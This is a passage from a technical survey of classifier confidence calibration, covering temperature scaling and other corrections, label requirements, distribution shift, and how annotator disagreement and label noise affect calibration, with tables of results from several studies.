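
Image classifiers are no longer generally overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks with three newer ones: ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly, compared with 81.8% for a ViT, but ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) was more than twice as high.

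Architecture alone doesn't explain the differences in calibration. Chidambaram and Ge measured an ECE of 0.094 for a widely downloaded ViT, while Hekler and colleagues measured 0.038 for a ViT of the same size from a different training run. Hekler and colleagues suspect that pretraining, altered training images and regularisation may contribute to the underconfidence, but they did not test these separately.

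Text classifiers vary even more. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) trained two encoders (networks that turn a text into a list of numbers) to sort social-media posts into joy, sadness, anger and fear. Both were strongly overconfident. The study also covers three decision models, a kind of system introduced in autumn 2026 that takes a question with a closed list of answers and gives each answer a probability. These had smaller calibration errors, and one was slightly underconfident.

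Some other text classifiers need little correction. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tests several versions of BERT, a common text encoder, on finding mistakes in medical reports. Versions with six or more layers had ECEs of about 0.03. The smallest version, with four layers, was the worst calibrated at 0.165, the reverse of the pattern Guo and colleagues saw. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) includes a similar encoder, RoBERTa, trained to recognise machine-written text. Its calibration error was close to zero on three of four kinds of text.

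| Classifier and task | Source | Raw ECE | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| ViT, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ViT from another training run, ImageNet | Chidambaram and Ge | 0.094 | 0.026 |
| Two encoders, emotions in posts | Piccolo and colleagues | 0.129 and 0.134 | 0.047 and 0.052 |
| Three decision models, emotions in posts | Piccolo and colleagues | 0.088 to 0.098 | 0.037 to 0.047 |
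| BERT with six or more layers, radiology reports | *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* | 0.027 to 0.033 | not tested |
| RoBERTa, machine-written text | *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* | 0.002 to 0.033 | not tested |

These values are only roughly comparable because the researchers binned the answers differently. Still, they vary so widely that a network's age, size and accuracy are not good guides to its calibration. Anyone who wants to use a particular classifier's confidence has to measure that classifier's calibration.

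### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling starts from a finished network and leaves its weights alone. The procedure is short:

1. Run the network on a held-out set and store the logits and the correct label of each example.
2. Choose a trial value for the temperature $T$, divide all the logits by it and apply the softmax.
3. Compute the average log loss of the resulting probabilities.
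4. Repeat with other values of $T$ and keep the one with the lowest loss.
5. Divide the logits of every future case by that $T$.

Suppose a network outputs the logits 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and toad. The softmax turns them into 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the answer is "cat" with confidence 0.94. Dividing the logits by a temperature of $T = 2$ gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The answer is still "cat", because dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it, so the method also works for underconfident networks.

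If the network gave these same logits to 100 held-out pictures, of which 74 showed cats, 16 dogs and 10 toads, the search would settle on a temperature of about 2. In general, setting the slope of the average log loss to zero gives the condition

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{i,k}(T)\, z_{i,k}$$

where $z_{i,k}$ is the logit of class $k$ for example $i$, $y_i$ is the correct class and $p_{i,k}(T)$ is the probability after scaling. On the left is the average logit of the correct class, and on the right the value this average would have if the scaled probabilities were true.

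That is a single condition for the whole held-out set, so individual confidence levels can still be wrong. Classifier B from the first section gave 600 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 90% of them were right. It gave another 400 a confidence of 0.85, and 65% of those were right. If its task has two classes, correcting the first group takes a temperature of 1.3 and correcting the second takes 2.8. A single temperature of about 1.6 gives the lowest log loss and changes the two confidences to 0.86 and 0.75. The ECE falls from 0.11 to 0.06, but the first group is now underconfident and the second is still overconfident.

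Real networks usually fit the method better than B does. When Guo and colleagues allowed a separate factor for each class, the fitted factors were nearly equal, and the results were about the same as with one temperature. They concluded that most of the miscalibration in their networks came from a single wrong scale.

### Other corrections and what they can spoil

| Method | What it adjusts | What it needs | What it can spoil |
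|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | A held-out set | Little, but it leaves errors that differ between confidence levels |
| Platt scaling | A slope and an offset | A held-out set and a two-class task | Answers near the boundary between the classes |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function | A larger held-out set | Differences between answers on the same step, and accuracy when there are many classes |
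| Label smoothing | The network itself | New training, but no extra labels for the fit | Discrimination and the information in the logits |

Platt scaling is an older method related to temperature scaling. For a two-class task with logit $z$, it outputs $\sigma(az+b)$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted on held-out data. The offset $b$ can correct a classifier that favours one class too often, but it also moves some cases across the 0.5 threshold, which changes their predicted class.

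Matrix scaling extends the idea to $K$ classes by fitting a full linear transformation of the logits, which has $K(K+1)$ parameters. For CIFAR-100 that is 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images to fit them. After matrix scaling, the ECE of their 110-layer ResNet rose from 0.165 to 0.255. A correction with that many parameters can still work well, however. The best multiclass method in *CalArena* has as many parameters as matrix scaling but adds penalties that depend on the number of classes and held-out examples.

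Isotonic regression assumes only one thing about the shape of the error, that a higher raw value should never get a lower corrected one. It fits the rising step function closest to the held-out outcomes. With enough data, it would replace B's 0.95 with 0.90 and its 0.85 with 0.65. According to *Calibration Bottleneck* (Wang and Zhang, 2024), methods of this kind usually need larger held-out sets than scaling does and often work less well.

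With many classes, the usual approach is to fit one step function per class and rescale the results to sum to 1, which can change the predicted class. Chidambaram and Ge used 10,000 held-out images for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, about ten per class. Isotonic regression reduced the accuracy of their ViT from 85.1% to 83.8%, and its ECE of 0.045 was worse than the 0.026 from temperature scaling. Histogram binning, which replaces every value in a bin with the share of correct outcomes in that bin, reduced accuracy to 82.0%. Both methods also gave some correct classes a probability of zero, which makes the log loss infinite.

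Hekler and colleagues found that a version of isotonic regression that leaves the predicted classes unchanged gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling on ImageNet. But on their four medical image datasets, which ranged from 780 ultrasound images to about 109,000 retinal scans, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable.

The choice of measure affects comparisons between correction methods. In *CalArena*, binning methods do well on ECE but often worsen the Brier score, because they assign the same confidence to answers the network had ranked differently. Smooth functions with a few parameters perform better.

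Label smoothing works during training. It replaces the hard label, which gives the right class 1 and all others 0, with a mixture of that label and equal probabilities:

$$y_k^{\text{smooth}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the right class gets 0.91 and every other class 0.01. Unlike an annotator distribution, these values are the same for a clear picture and a blurred one. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, compared the method with temperature scaling:

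| Task | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Hard labels and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| English–German translation (next word) | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

The values are ECEs. Label smoothing helped each time, but temperature scaling did at least as well without retraining the network. Smoothing also shifts the prediction that minimizes the log loss. If the right class has a true probability $q$, the minimum is at $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha/K$. For $q = 0.99$ in the ten-class example this is 0.90, so a network that learned its task perfectly would be underconfident. Smoothing can improve calibration because this bias offsets the overconfidence from fitting the training labels too closely, but the two may not be equally large.

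Label smoothing also removes information from the logits. Müller and colleagues found that it pulls all training examples of a class into a tight cluster, so the logits no longer show that one picture of a cat looks more like a dog than another does. This matters for distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without smoothing had an error of 0.67% and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

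In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found that label smoothing also harms discrimination. Across a range of large tasks, it made confidence less useful for picking out wrong answers to reject, though they could recover the lost performance by normalising the logits after training. Poorer discrimination is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to send doubtful cases to a person, because temperature scaling can correct a wrong scale much more easily than a poor ranking.

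Wang and Zhang report a related problem with weight decay. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, increasing weight decay reduced the raw ECE up to a point, in line with Guo and colleagues' result, but the ECE after temperature scaling kept rising. Developers who plan to correct the confidence should therefore compare networks after the correction.

### How many labels a check takes

A correction has to be fitted on examples that the network was not trained on. Once the network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up the logits always lowers the log loss on them, as explained in the previous section. A correction fitted to those examples would therefore push every confidence towards 1, even if the network still makes mistakes on new cases.

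Fitting one temperature on held-out data takes few labels and a fraction of a second. For the film reviews, Guo and colleagues fitted it on 872 held-out sentences, and the ECE fell from 0.066 to 0.018.

Checking whether a particular confidence value is right takes more. If 90% of the answers in a group are right, the share observed among 100 of them has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A result anywhere between 84% and 96% would be unsurprising. To make a gap of $\delta$ between the claimed and the true share equal to two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a gap seriously, one needs about

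$$n = \frac{4\,q(1-q)}{\delta^2}$$

labels, where $q$ is the true share of right answers.

| Claimed | True | Labels needed in that group | Errors expected if the claim is true | Errors expected in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | about 200 | 20 | 30 |
| 99% | 98% | about 800 | 8 | 16 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | about 8,000 | 8 | 16 |

In the last two rows, the classifier makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies, and those few errors are the evidence of miscalibration. When errors are ten times rarer, collecting the same number takes ten times as many labels. All of these labels must be for answers in the confidence range being checked. If only 5% of a classifier's answers have a confidence near 0.99, a random sample needs about 16,000 labelled cases to include 800 such answers.

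In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, every model except the four-layer one put 80% to 98% of its scores into the bins next to 0 and 1. A random sample then contains many extreme scores but very few in the middle. The low ECE of the larger BERT models is therefore mostly evidence that their extreme scores are calibrated, though a reader may need the most guidance on a report with a score of 0.6.

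### Binned errors and rare classes

Small samples inflate the ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 1,000 answers with confidences close to 0.8, and an analyst sorts them into ten bins of 100. By chance, the share of right answers in a bin will differ from the confidence by about 0.03 on average. The ECE uses the absolute values of these differences, so they don't cancel, and the result is about 0.03 instead of 0. With 100 bins of ten answers each, it would be about 0.10.

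This chance error also depends on accuracy. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier with confidences close to 0.98 would have an ECE of only about 0.01, so it would seem better calibrated than the first. Minderer and colleagues show that this can make comparisons misleading. In one family of ResNets, the more accurate models had either a lower or a higher ECE than the less accurate ones, depending on the number of bins. In Piccolo and colleagues' study, chance may also explain part of the error of about 0.05 that remained after correction, since the smallest test set had only 163 texts.

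Rare classes have few labelled examples, and average calibration error can hide mistakes on them. If a diagnosis applies to one patient record in 1,000, then 10,000 labelled records contain about ten examples of it. A classifier can correctly output a value near 0 for almost every record, so its average calibration error for that diagnosis will be tiny even if its few positive predictions are badly wrong.

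*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) examines calibration in two tasks where a text can have several labels: news topics and medical codes. With bins of equal width, 73% of the non-empty bins for the news topics held ten examples or fewer. With equally full bins, nearly all the bins covered values close to 0, and the positive predictions fell into one very wide bin. Rare labels then seemed better calibrated than common ones. Henning and colleagues instead bin the positive and negative predictions separately and weight the two groups equally. By this measure, a BERT classifier's confidence was off by an average of 5.0 points for common topics and 8.3 points for topics with fewer than 100 training examples.

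Common remedies for rare classes can make a classifier's confidence in those classes less accurate. Developers often give positive examples of a rare class extra weight in the loss, or show them to the network more often. If every positive counts ten times, the output that minimizes the loss for a class with a true probability of 1% is $10 \times 0.01/(10 \times 0.01 + 0.99)$, or about 9%. In Henning and colleagues' news experiment, repeating rare examples increased the calibration error for rare topics from 8.3 to 11.8 points, and one weighting scheme increased it to 20.4. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, reduced the error from 8.3 to 6.3.

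Dividing the weights out afterwards should in theory undo this kind of distortion. But when Piccolo and colleagues did this for their emotion encoders, calibration did not change, so the weights were not the main source of the error there.

### When the data change

A temperature fitted on old data stays correct only while the relation between logits and accuracy stays the same. On harder or unfamiliar cases, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence. Suppose an underconfident network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. On lower-quality images, its accuracy might fall to 75% and its confidence to 72%, which narrows the gap from 9 points to 3. If temperature scaling had first raised its average confidence to 86%, its confidence on the lower-quality images might be 82%, making it overconfident by 7 points.

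Hekler and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. On a new set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, the uncorrected ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer, underconfident networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE on damaged pictures by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of severity. For ConvNeXt, it still improved calibration on the new photographs but worsened it on the ones chosen to fool a ResNet.

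Minderer and colleagues found that the networks that were best calibrated on clean pictures were also best calibrated on shifted ones. The newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested don't fit that pattern, since they were poorly calibrated on clean pictures and their calibration improved under a moderate shift. But underconfidence on clean pictures doesn't reliably protect a network's calibration under shift. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks to classify skin lesions and then damaged the pictures, calibration worsened along with accuracy in every network they tested, including ConvNeXt.

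Fresh labels from the new data do help. Piccolo and colleagues took encoders trained on one emotion dataset and applied them to others, with these results:

| Correction on the new dataset | ECE of the two encoders |
|---|---|
| None | 0.195 and 0.226 |
| Temperature fitted on the old dataset | 0.101 and 0.120 |
| Temperature fitted on labels from the new dataset | 0.059 for both |

The old temperature removed about half of the calibration error, and removing most of the rest required new labels. Even then, the encoders were much less useful than ones trained on the new dataset. Their Brier scores, summed over the four classes, were 0.37 and 0.44, compared with about 0.27 for encoders trained and corrected on that dataset. A new temperature brings confidence closer to the lower accuracy but doesn't improve the answers.

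### Where cheap correction is enough

Fitting a single number, which takes under a second, often removes most of the calibration error, and for some data this nearly solves the problem. Several hundred to a few thousand labels are usually enough if new cases come from the same source as the held-out set, the classes are reasonably common, and users need a value that is right on average to within a few points. Sorting ordinary photographs or routine news articles can meet these conditions.

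Some classifiers hardly need correcting. *CalArena* compares dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments and scores each by the share of competitors it beats on the Brier score. For well-tuned classical models on tabular data with two classes, the uncorrected output beat about half of its competitors, and the best correction beat only about 60%. Correction clearly helped image networks, where the uncorrected output beat fewer than 20%.

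Softmax outputs are hard to correct when labels are scarce where the confidence value matters. A hospital that buys a new scanner has no labelled images from it at first, and a temperature fitted on the old scanner's images may improve or worsen calibration on the new one. A company that wants to act without review on answers with 99.9% confidence needs thousands of labels in that range alone, and needs new ones whenever its data change noticeably. For a rare diagnosis, even a large archive may contain too few cases. A single temperature also leaves calibration errors that differ between groups of patients, because the same temperature is applied to every group.

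All of these corrections also treat the held-out labels as correct, so a correction fitted to majority-vote labels makes the confidence match how often the classifier agrees with the majority rather than with individual annotators.

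## Experiments with repeated labels: what annotator disagreement and error do to calibration

Fitting a correction to majority labels can move a classifier's confidence further from what individual annotators would say. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with artificial data in three clusters. All annotators put the left cluster in class 0 and the right cluster in class 2. In the middle cluster, 70% choose class 1 and 30% class 2, so the majority label there is always class 1. A small network learns from the majority labels, and three standard methods then correct its confidence using held-out majority labels.

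| Correction | ECE against majority labels | ECE against annotators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0325 | 0.0626 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0111 | 0.0964 |
| Platt scaling | 0.0068 | 0.0970 |
| Histogram binning | 0.0132 | 0.0965 |

For the right-hand column, Tao and colleagues draw one label per point at random from the annotator distribution, compute the ECE, and average it over 100 draws. All three corrections increase the ECE against these sampled labels by about half, although they seem to work if one looks only at the majority labels.

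The middle cluster causes this. The network usually predicts class 1 there, and every held-out label is class 1, so the log loss keeps falling as confidence rises towards 1. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which raised confidence, but an annotator picked at random chooses class 1 there only 70% of the time.

The effect on the temperature is easy to derive for two classes. Suppose the logits differ by $\Delta$, so that the confidence after scaling is $\sigma(\Delta/T)$, and a share $q$ of annotators agree with the answer. The expected log loss is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta/T) = q$, which gives

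$$T = \frac{\Delta}{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

For $\Delta = 2$, a raw confidence of 0.88, and $q = 0.7$, the best temperature is about 2.4. Using the majority label sets $q = 1$, which lowers the best temperature for that item to 0. In a real held-out set, the classifier's mistakes keep the fitted temperature above 0. Tao and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that majority labels lead to a lower temperature than the annotator distribution does whenever the classifier's confidence on ambiguous items exceeds the share of annotators who agree with it.

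### Results on real annotations

Two datasets with many votes per item make it possible to test this on real disagreement. CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes on each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10. ChaosNLI has 100 votes on each of 3,113 language-inference items, for which annotators decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Tao and colleagues also used two sets of skin-lesion images, but had to simulate the annotators.

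| Data and network | Raw ECE against annotators | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from one random annotation per item | Temperature from all annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | 0.278 | 0.106 | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa | 0.360 | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
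| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet (simulated annotators) | 0.259 | 0.187 | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| DermaMNIST, ResNet (simulated annotators) | 0.346 | 0.223 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

Fitting to majority labels improved calibration to the annotators here, unlike in the artificial example. The raw networks were overconfident even when measured against the majority labels, so fitting to those labels raised the temperature, but not enough. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10H, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the annotator distribution. On both CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, fitting a more flexible correction with a full matrix of parameters to the majority labels left a slightly larger error than fitting one temperature.

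Using one randomly chosen annotation per item worked as well as using all of them. Each annotation is an unbiased draw from the annotator distribution, like a patient's survival in the earlier example, and the fit averages over thousands of draws. When Tao and colleagues repeated the draw for the ResNet, the temperature varied by only about 0.04. Around 250 pictures were enough to bring the ECE below 0.02. Adding pictures with majority labels made no difference, because those labels all have the same bias.

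Collecting more votes per picture can make calibration worse if developers keep only the majority label. Suppose 70% of all possible annotators would call a picture a cat. One annotator's label is "cat" 70% of the time, the majority of three annotators 78% of the time, the majority of five 84%, and the majority of 51 almost always. Tao and colleagues saw the same trend on CIFAR-10H, where the error that remained after fitting temperature scaling to majority labels grew with the number of annotations per picture.

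Many datasets no longer include the annotators' individual votes. For these, Tao and colleagues smooth the majority labels before fitting the temperature, and base the amount of smoothing on the classifier's average uncertainty. The ECE fell to 0.016 for the ResNet on CIFAR-10H and to 0.042 for RoBERTa on ChaosNLI. For a ViT on the ISIC skin lesions, it fell only from 0.170 with ordinary temperature scaling to 0.155. The method relies on the classifier's average uncertainty being close to the annotators' average disagreement, which nobody can check with majority labels alone.

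### Which items are ambiguous

Confidence that matches the annotators on average can still be too low for clear items and too high for disputed ones, as in the earlier example of easy and hard questions.

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) measured separately how closely a classifier's probabilities match the share of annotators who chose each label and how well its uncertainty tracks their disagreement. Kohli trained versions of DeBERTa on 2,179 ChaosNLI items, using majority labels, smoothed majority labels or the distribution of all 100 votes on each item, and tested them on 467 other items. One measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the annotator distribution and the classifier's output. Another was the correlation between the entropy of the classifier's output and the entropy of the votes. Entropy is 0 when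 all the probability is on one class and highest when it is spread evenly, so a strong correlation means the classifier tends to be least certain about the items on which people disagree most.

| Training labels | ECE against majority labels | Calibration error against annotators | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.036 | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.182 | 0.487 |
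| Smoothed, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.177 | 0.460 |
| Annotator distributions | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Of the four methods, training on majority labels gives the best ECE when calibration is measured against majority labels, but the worst calibration when it is measured against the annotators' labels. When annotators disagree, the usual ECE treats a classifier as underconfident if its confidence matches the share of annotators who chose the label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) raised this objection. According to Kohli, the paper showed that calibration to the majority class is theoretically problematic when people inherently disagree, and derived measures that work item by item. Tao and colleagues keep the ECE because it is practical, but draw its labels from the annotators and also report proper scores.

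Label smoothing, which adds the same doubt to every label, improved the KL divergence but not the entropy correlation. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the KL divergence was 0.177 on each of the clearest, middle and most disputed thirds of the items. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it was 0.143 on the most disputed third, better than the 0.167 from annotator distributions. But on the clearest third it was 0.265, compared with 0.121 from annotator distributions.

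Kohli then varied the number of votes per item. The table gives the share of the improvement from majority labels to all 100 votes that each smaller number achieved:

| Votes per item | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular class, and a few votes are enough to estimate that share fairly well. Separating clear items from disputed ones takes more votes. Three votes will be unanimous 37% of the time on an item where annotators split 70 to 30, and 73% of the time on an item where they split 90 to 10, so three matching votes are weak evidence that an item is clear. With 20 votes, the chance of unanimity falls to 0.1% for the first item and 12% for the second.

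Kohli found a similar gap on conversations that annotators had rated as safe or unsafe, where three votes gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other tasks. They may also be slightly optimistic, because Kohli always used all 100 votes on the validation items to decide when to stop training.

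These results are compatible with those of Tao and colleagues, even though one study needed one vote per item and the other needed 20 to 50. A temperature is a single number for the whole dataset, so the noise in individual votes averages out. But rescaling all confidences together hardly changes which items the classifier is least sure about. To predict disagreement item by item, a classifier has to learn from the votes on particular items. Kohli's results with temperature scaling support this reading. After Kohli fitted a temperature to the annotator distributions, the best network trained with label smoothing had a KL divergence of 0.161, but its entropy correlation was still only 0.494.

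It remains unclear how best to spend a fixed labelling budget. In principle, a network can also learn which kinds of item are ambiguous from single votes on a very large number of items, just as it can learn survival probabilities from single outcomes. Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether 20,000 votes improve calibration more when spread over 1,000 items or over 20,000.

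### Correcting an existing classifier or retraining it

Companies that already run a classifier may not want to retrain it. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared retraining a cyberbullying classifier with calibrating an existing one. Five annotators graded each of 9,553 Instagram comments as mild, moderate or severe, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of them. The comparison used a Brier score, which takes the squared difference between the classifier's probability for each level and the share of annotators who chose it, then sums over the three levels.

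Even a perfect classifier would not score 0, because five votes are only a sample. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a comment moderate and 40% severe, the shares among five of them differ from the true shares by an average of $(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6)/5 = 0.096$ on this measure. Bisharat and colleagues estimate that this average is 0.069 for their comments, and treat the difference between the uncorrected classifier's score and 0.069 as the amount a better method could remove.

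| Step | Brier score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels, uncorrected | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| More flexible correction fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| 12-parameter correction fitted to annotator distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retrained on annotator distributions, then corrected | 0.137 | 70% |

Most of the improvement came from correcting overconfidence, which required only majority labels. Using the annotator distributions in the correction brought a further improvement. Retraining added a small gain that was consistent across repeated runs. It may be impossible for any classifier that sees only the text to close the remaining 30% of the gap.

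The 12-parameter correction worked about as well with one label per comment as with all five, as Tao and colleagues found for a single temperature. But it did not beat temperature scaling on the two other datasets that Bisharat and colleagues tried, one on irony and one on abuse of chatbots. On irony both methods closed 63% of the gap, and on abuse the 12-parameter correction closed 22%, compared with 27% for temperature scaling.

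The experiment also illustrates that accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier predicts annotator disagreement. Before any correction, the classifiers trained on majority labels and on annotator distributions were almost equally good at picking the majority label, but their Brier scores against the annotators were 0.294 and 0.155, respectively.

### Separating soft labels from corrected labels

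Researchers first collected repeated labels mainly to improve training. In *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2017) added 180 sentence pairs with soft labels, each based on labels from 1,000 crowd workers, to about 550,000 pairs with one label each. This improved test accuracy in some settings, and helped more than adding 180,000 new pairs with single labels. Peterson and colleagues (2019) then published the CIFAR-10H votes. As Collins, Bhatt and Weller later recounted, training on these votes made image classifiers more robust and helped them generalise.

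Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, object that such experiments mix two effects. Asking many people about a picture yields a soft label, but it can also correct a label that was wrong. To separate the two, they trained networks on the original labels, on the majority labels from a new round of annotation, and on soft labels from the same round. They used pictures from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of artificial digits that blend two numerals and whose original labels came from a model. Their 480 annotators, an average of six per picture, answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST pictures and 33% of the artificial ones.

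The results for LeNet, the most capable of their three networks, were as follows:

| Pictures | Accuracy gain from new majority labels (points) | Further gain from soft labels (points) | KL divergence with original, new majority and soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators agreed | −0.4 | +1.6 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 |
| MNIST, annotators disagreed | −0.2 | +2.9 | 2.21, 1.66, 0.67 |
| Artificial digits, annotators agreed | +14.8 | +4.0 | 0.53, 0.27, 0.26 |
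| Artificial digits, annotators disagreed | +4.4 | +4.4 | 1.61, 0.91, 0.48 |

On the artificial digits that annotators agreed on, nearly four fifths of the gain in accuracy came from correcting labels. Comparing only the first and last stages would have made the whole gain look like an effect of soft labels. Soft labels had a clearer effect on the probabilities for disputed pictures, where they cut the KL divergence by 47% to 60% compared with majority labels from the same annotators. They made almost no difference on undisputed pictures.

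These gains came with about six annotations per picture, far fewer than the 51 in CIFAR-10H. But Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately used simple digits and small networks, and they warn against assuming similar results for medical images or language.

### Asking annotators for probabilities

A vote doesn't show how sure the annotator was. If every annotator is 51% sure that a picture shows a cat and 49% sure that it shows a dog, they will all vote "cat" and the picture will seem unambiguous. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) therefore asked 248 people for probabilities. Each person named the most likely class and its probability, could add a second class and its probability, and marked the classes that were definitely wrong. About six people did this for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, most of which Collins and colleagues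 had chosen because the CIFAR-10H annotators disagreed about them.

They then trained three kinds of network on 7,000 pictures and varied the labels of 900 of them. The test compared the networks' outputs with votes on other pictures:

| Labels of the 900 pictures | Log loss against annotators | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Equal probability for every class | 1.60 | 0.203 |
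| Votes of about 51 people | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| Probabilities from about six people | 1.37 | 0.203 |

Six people's probabilities did about as well as 51 people's votes. The calibration column is weak evidence for this, because any labels that discouraged certainty on these 900 pictures improved the calibration error, and labels with no information about the pictures did equally well. Only the log loss shows that the human answers did more than discourage certainty.

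The method needs fewer annotators but takes more time in total. A vote took a median of 1.8 seconds and a full set of probabilities 32 seconds, so each picture took about 92 seconds for 51 votes and 192 seconds for six sets of probabilities. The method can still be worthwhile for medical images, where finding 51 qualified readers may be impossible. With only one annotator per picture, training on that person's probabilities gave better results than training on a single vote. But marking every impossible class isn't practical for a task with hundreds of classes.

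People's stated probabilities can also be wrong, which is why Pavlovic and colleagues preferred "yes", "no" and "unsure" to numbers. In *Learning with Confidence*, de Vries and Thierens (2024) simulated the effect of such errors. They drew points from two overlapping groups and estimated the centre of one group, using either each point's true class (a hard label) or its exact probability of belonging to each group. Exact probabilities gave better estimates at every sample size, especially with few points. When they added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the probabilities, the hard labels, which had no errors, gave better estimates once the sample was large enough.

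Random errors don't fully average out here because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. In this simulation, a true probability of 0.01 becomes 0.045 on average after the errors are added and negative values are set to 0. This bias is considerable for a rare class because most points have probabilities near 0, which fits the simulation's finding that noisy probabilities did worst for the rarest classes in large samples. Hard labels from real annotators also contain errors. On hospital data about urinary tract infections, where experts had recorded their confidence, de Vries and Thierens found that models trained on soft labels predicted the experts' hard labels as well as models trained the usual way and gave more accurate confidence estimates.

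### When the labels are wrong

In the experiments above, disagreement mostly counts as information about the item. It can also come from mistakes, and then a random annotation is a biased label. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, examine yes-or-no questions that have one true answer. Suppose an annotator says "yes" with probability $a$ when the truth is "no", and with probability $b$ when the truth is "yes". Among cases where the true frequency of "yes" is $m$, the annotator's labels have a frequency of

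$$a + (b - a)\,m$$

With 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.90$. A true frequency of 0.90 then appears as 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.815. A classifier that correctly outputs 0.90 seems overconfident by 8.5 points, and a correction fitted to these labels would make it underconfident. A true frequency of 0.01 appears as 0.059, almost six times too high. Labelling more cases makes the estimate of 0.815 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.90.

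Majority voting can reduce this kind of error. If three annotators have these error rates and err independently, the majority is wrong on 0.7% of the true "no" cases and 2.8% of the true "yes" cases, and a frequency of 0.90 appears as 0.876. Majority voting therefore reduces the bias from independent mistakes, even though it biases calibration when annotators genuinely disagree. It helps much less if all three tend to misread the same difficult cases.

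If the error rates are known, Hanada and Futami replace each label $A$, coded as 1 or 0, with

$$\frac{A - a}{b - a}$$

In the example, each "yes" counts as 1.12 and each "no" as −0.06. Neither value is a possible probability, but averaging them over cases where 81.5% of the labels are "yes" gives 0.90 again.

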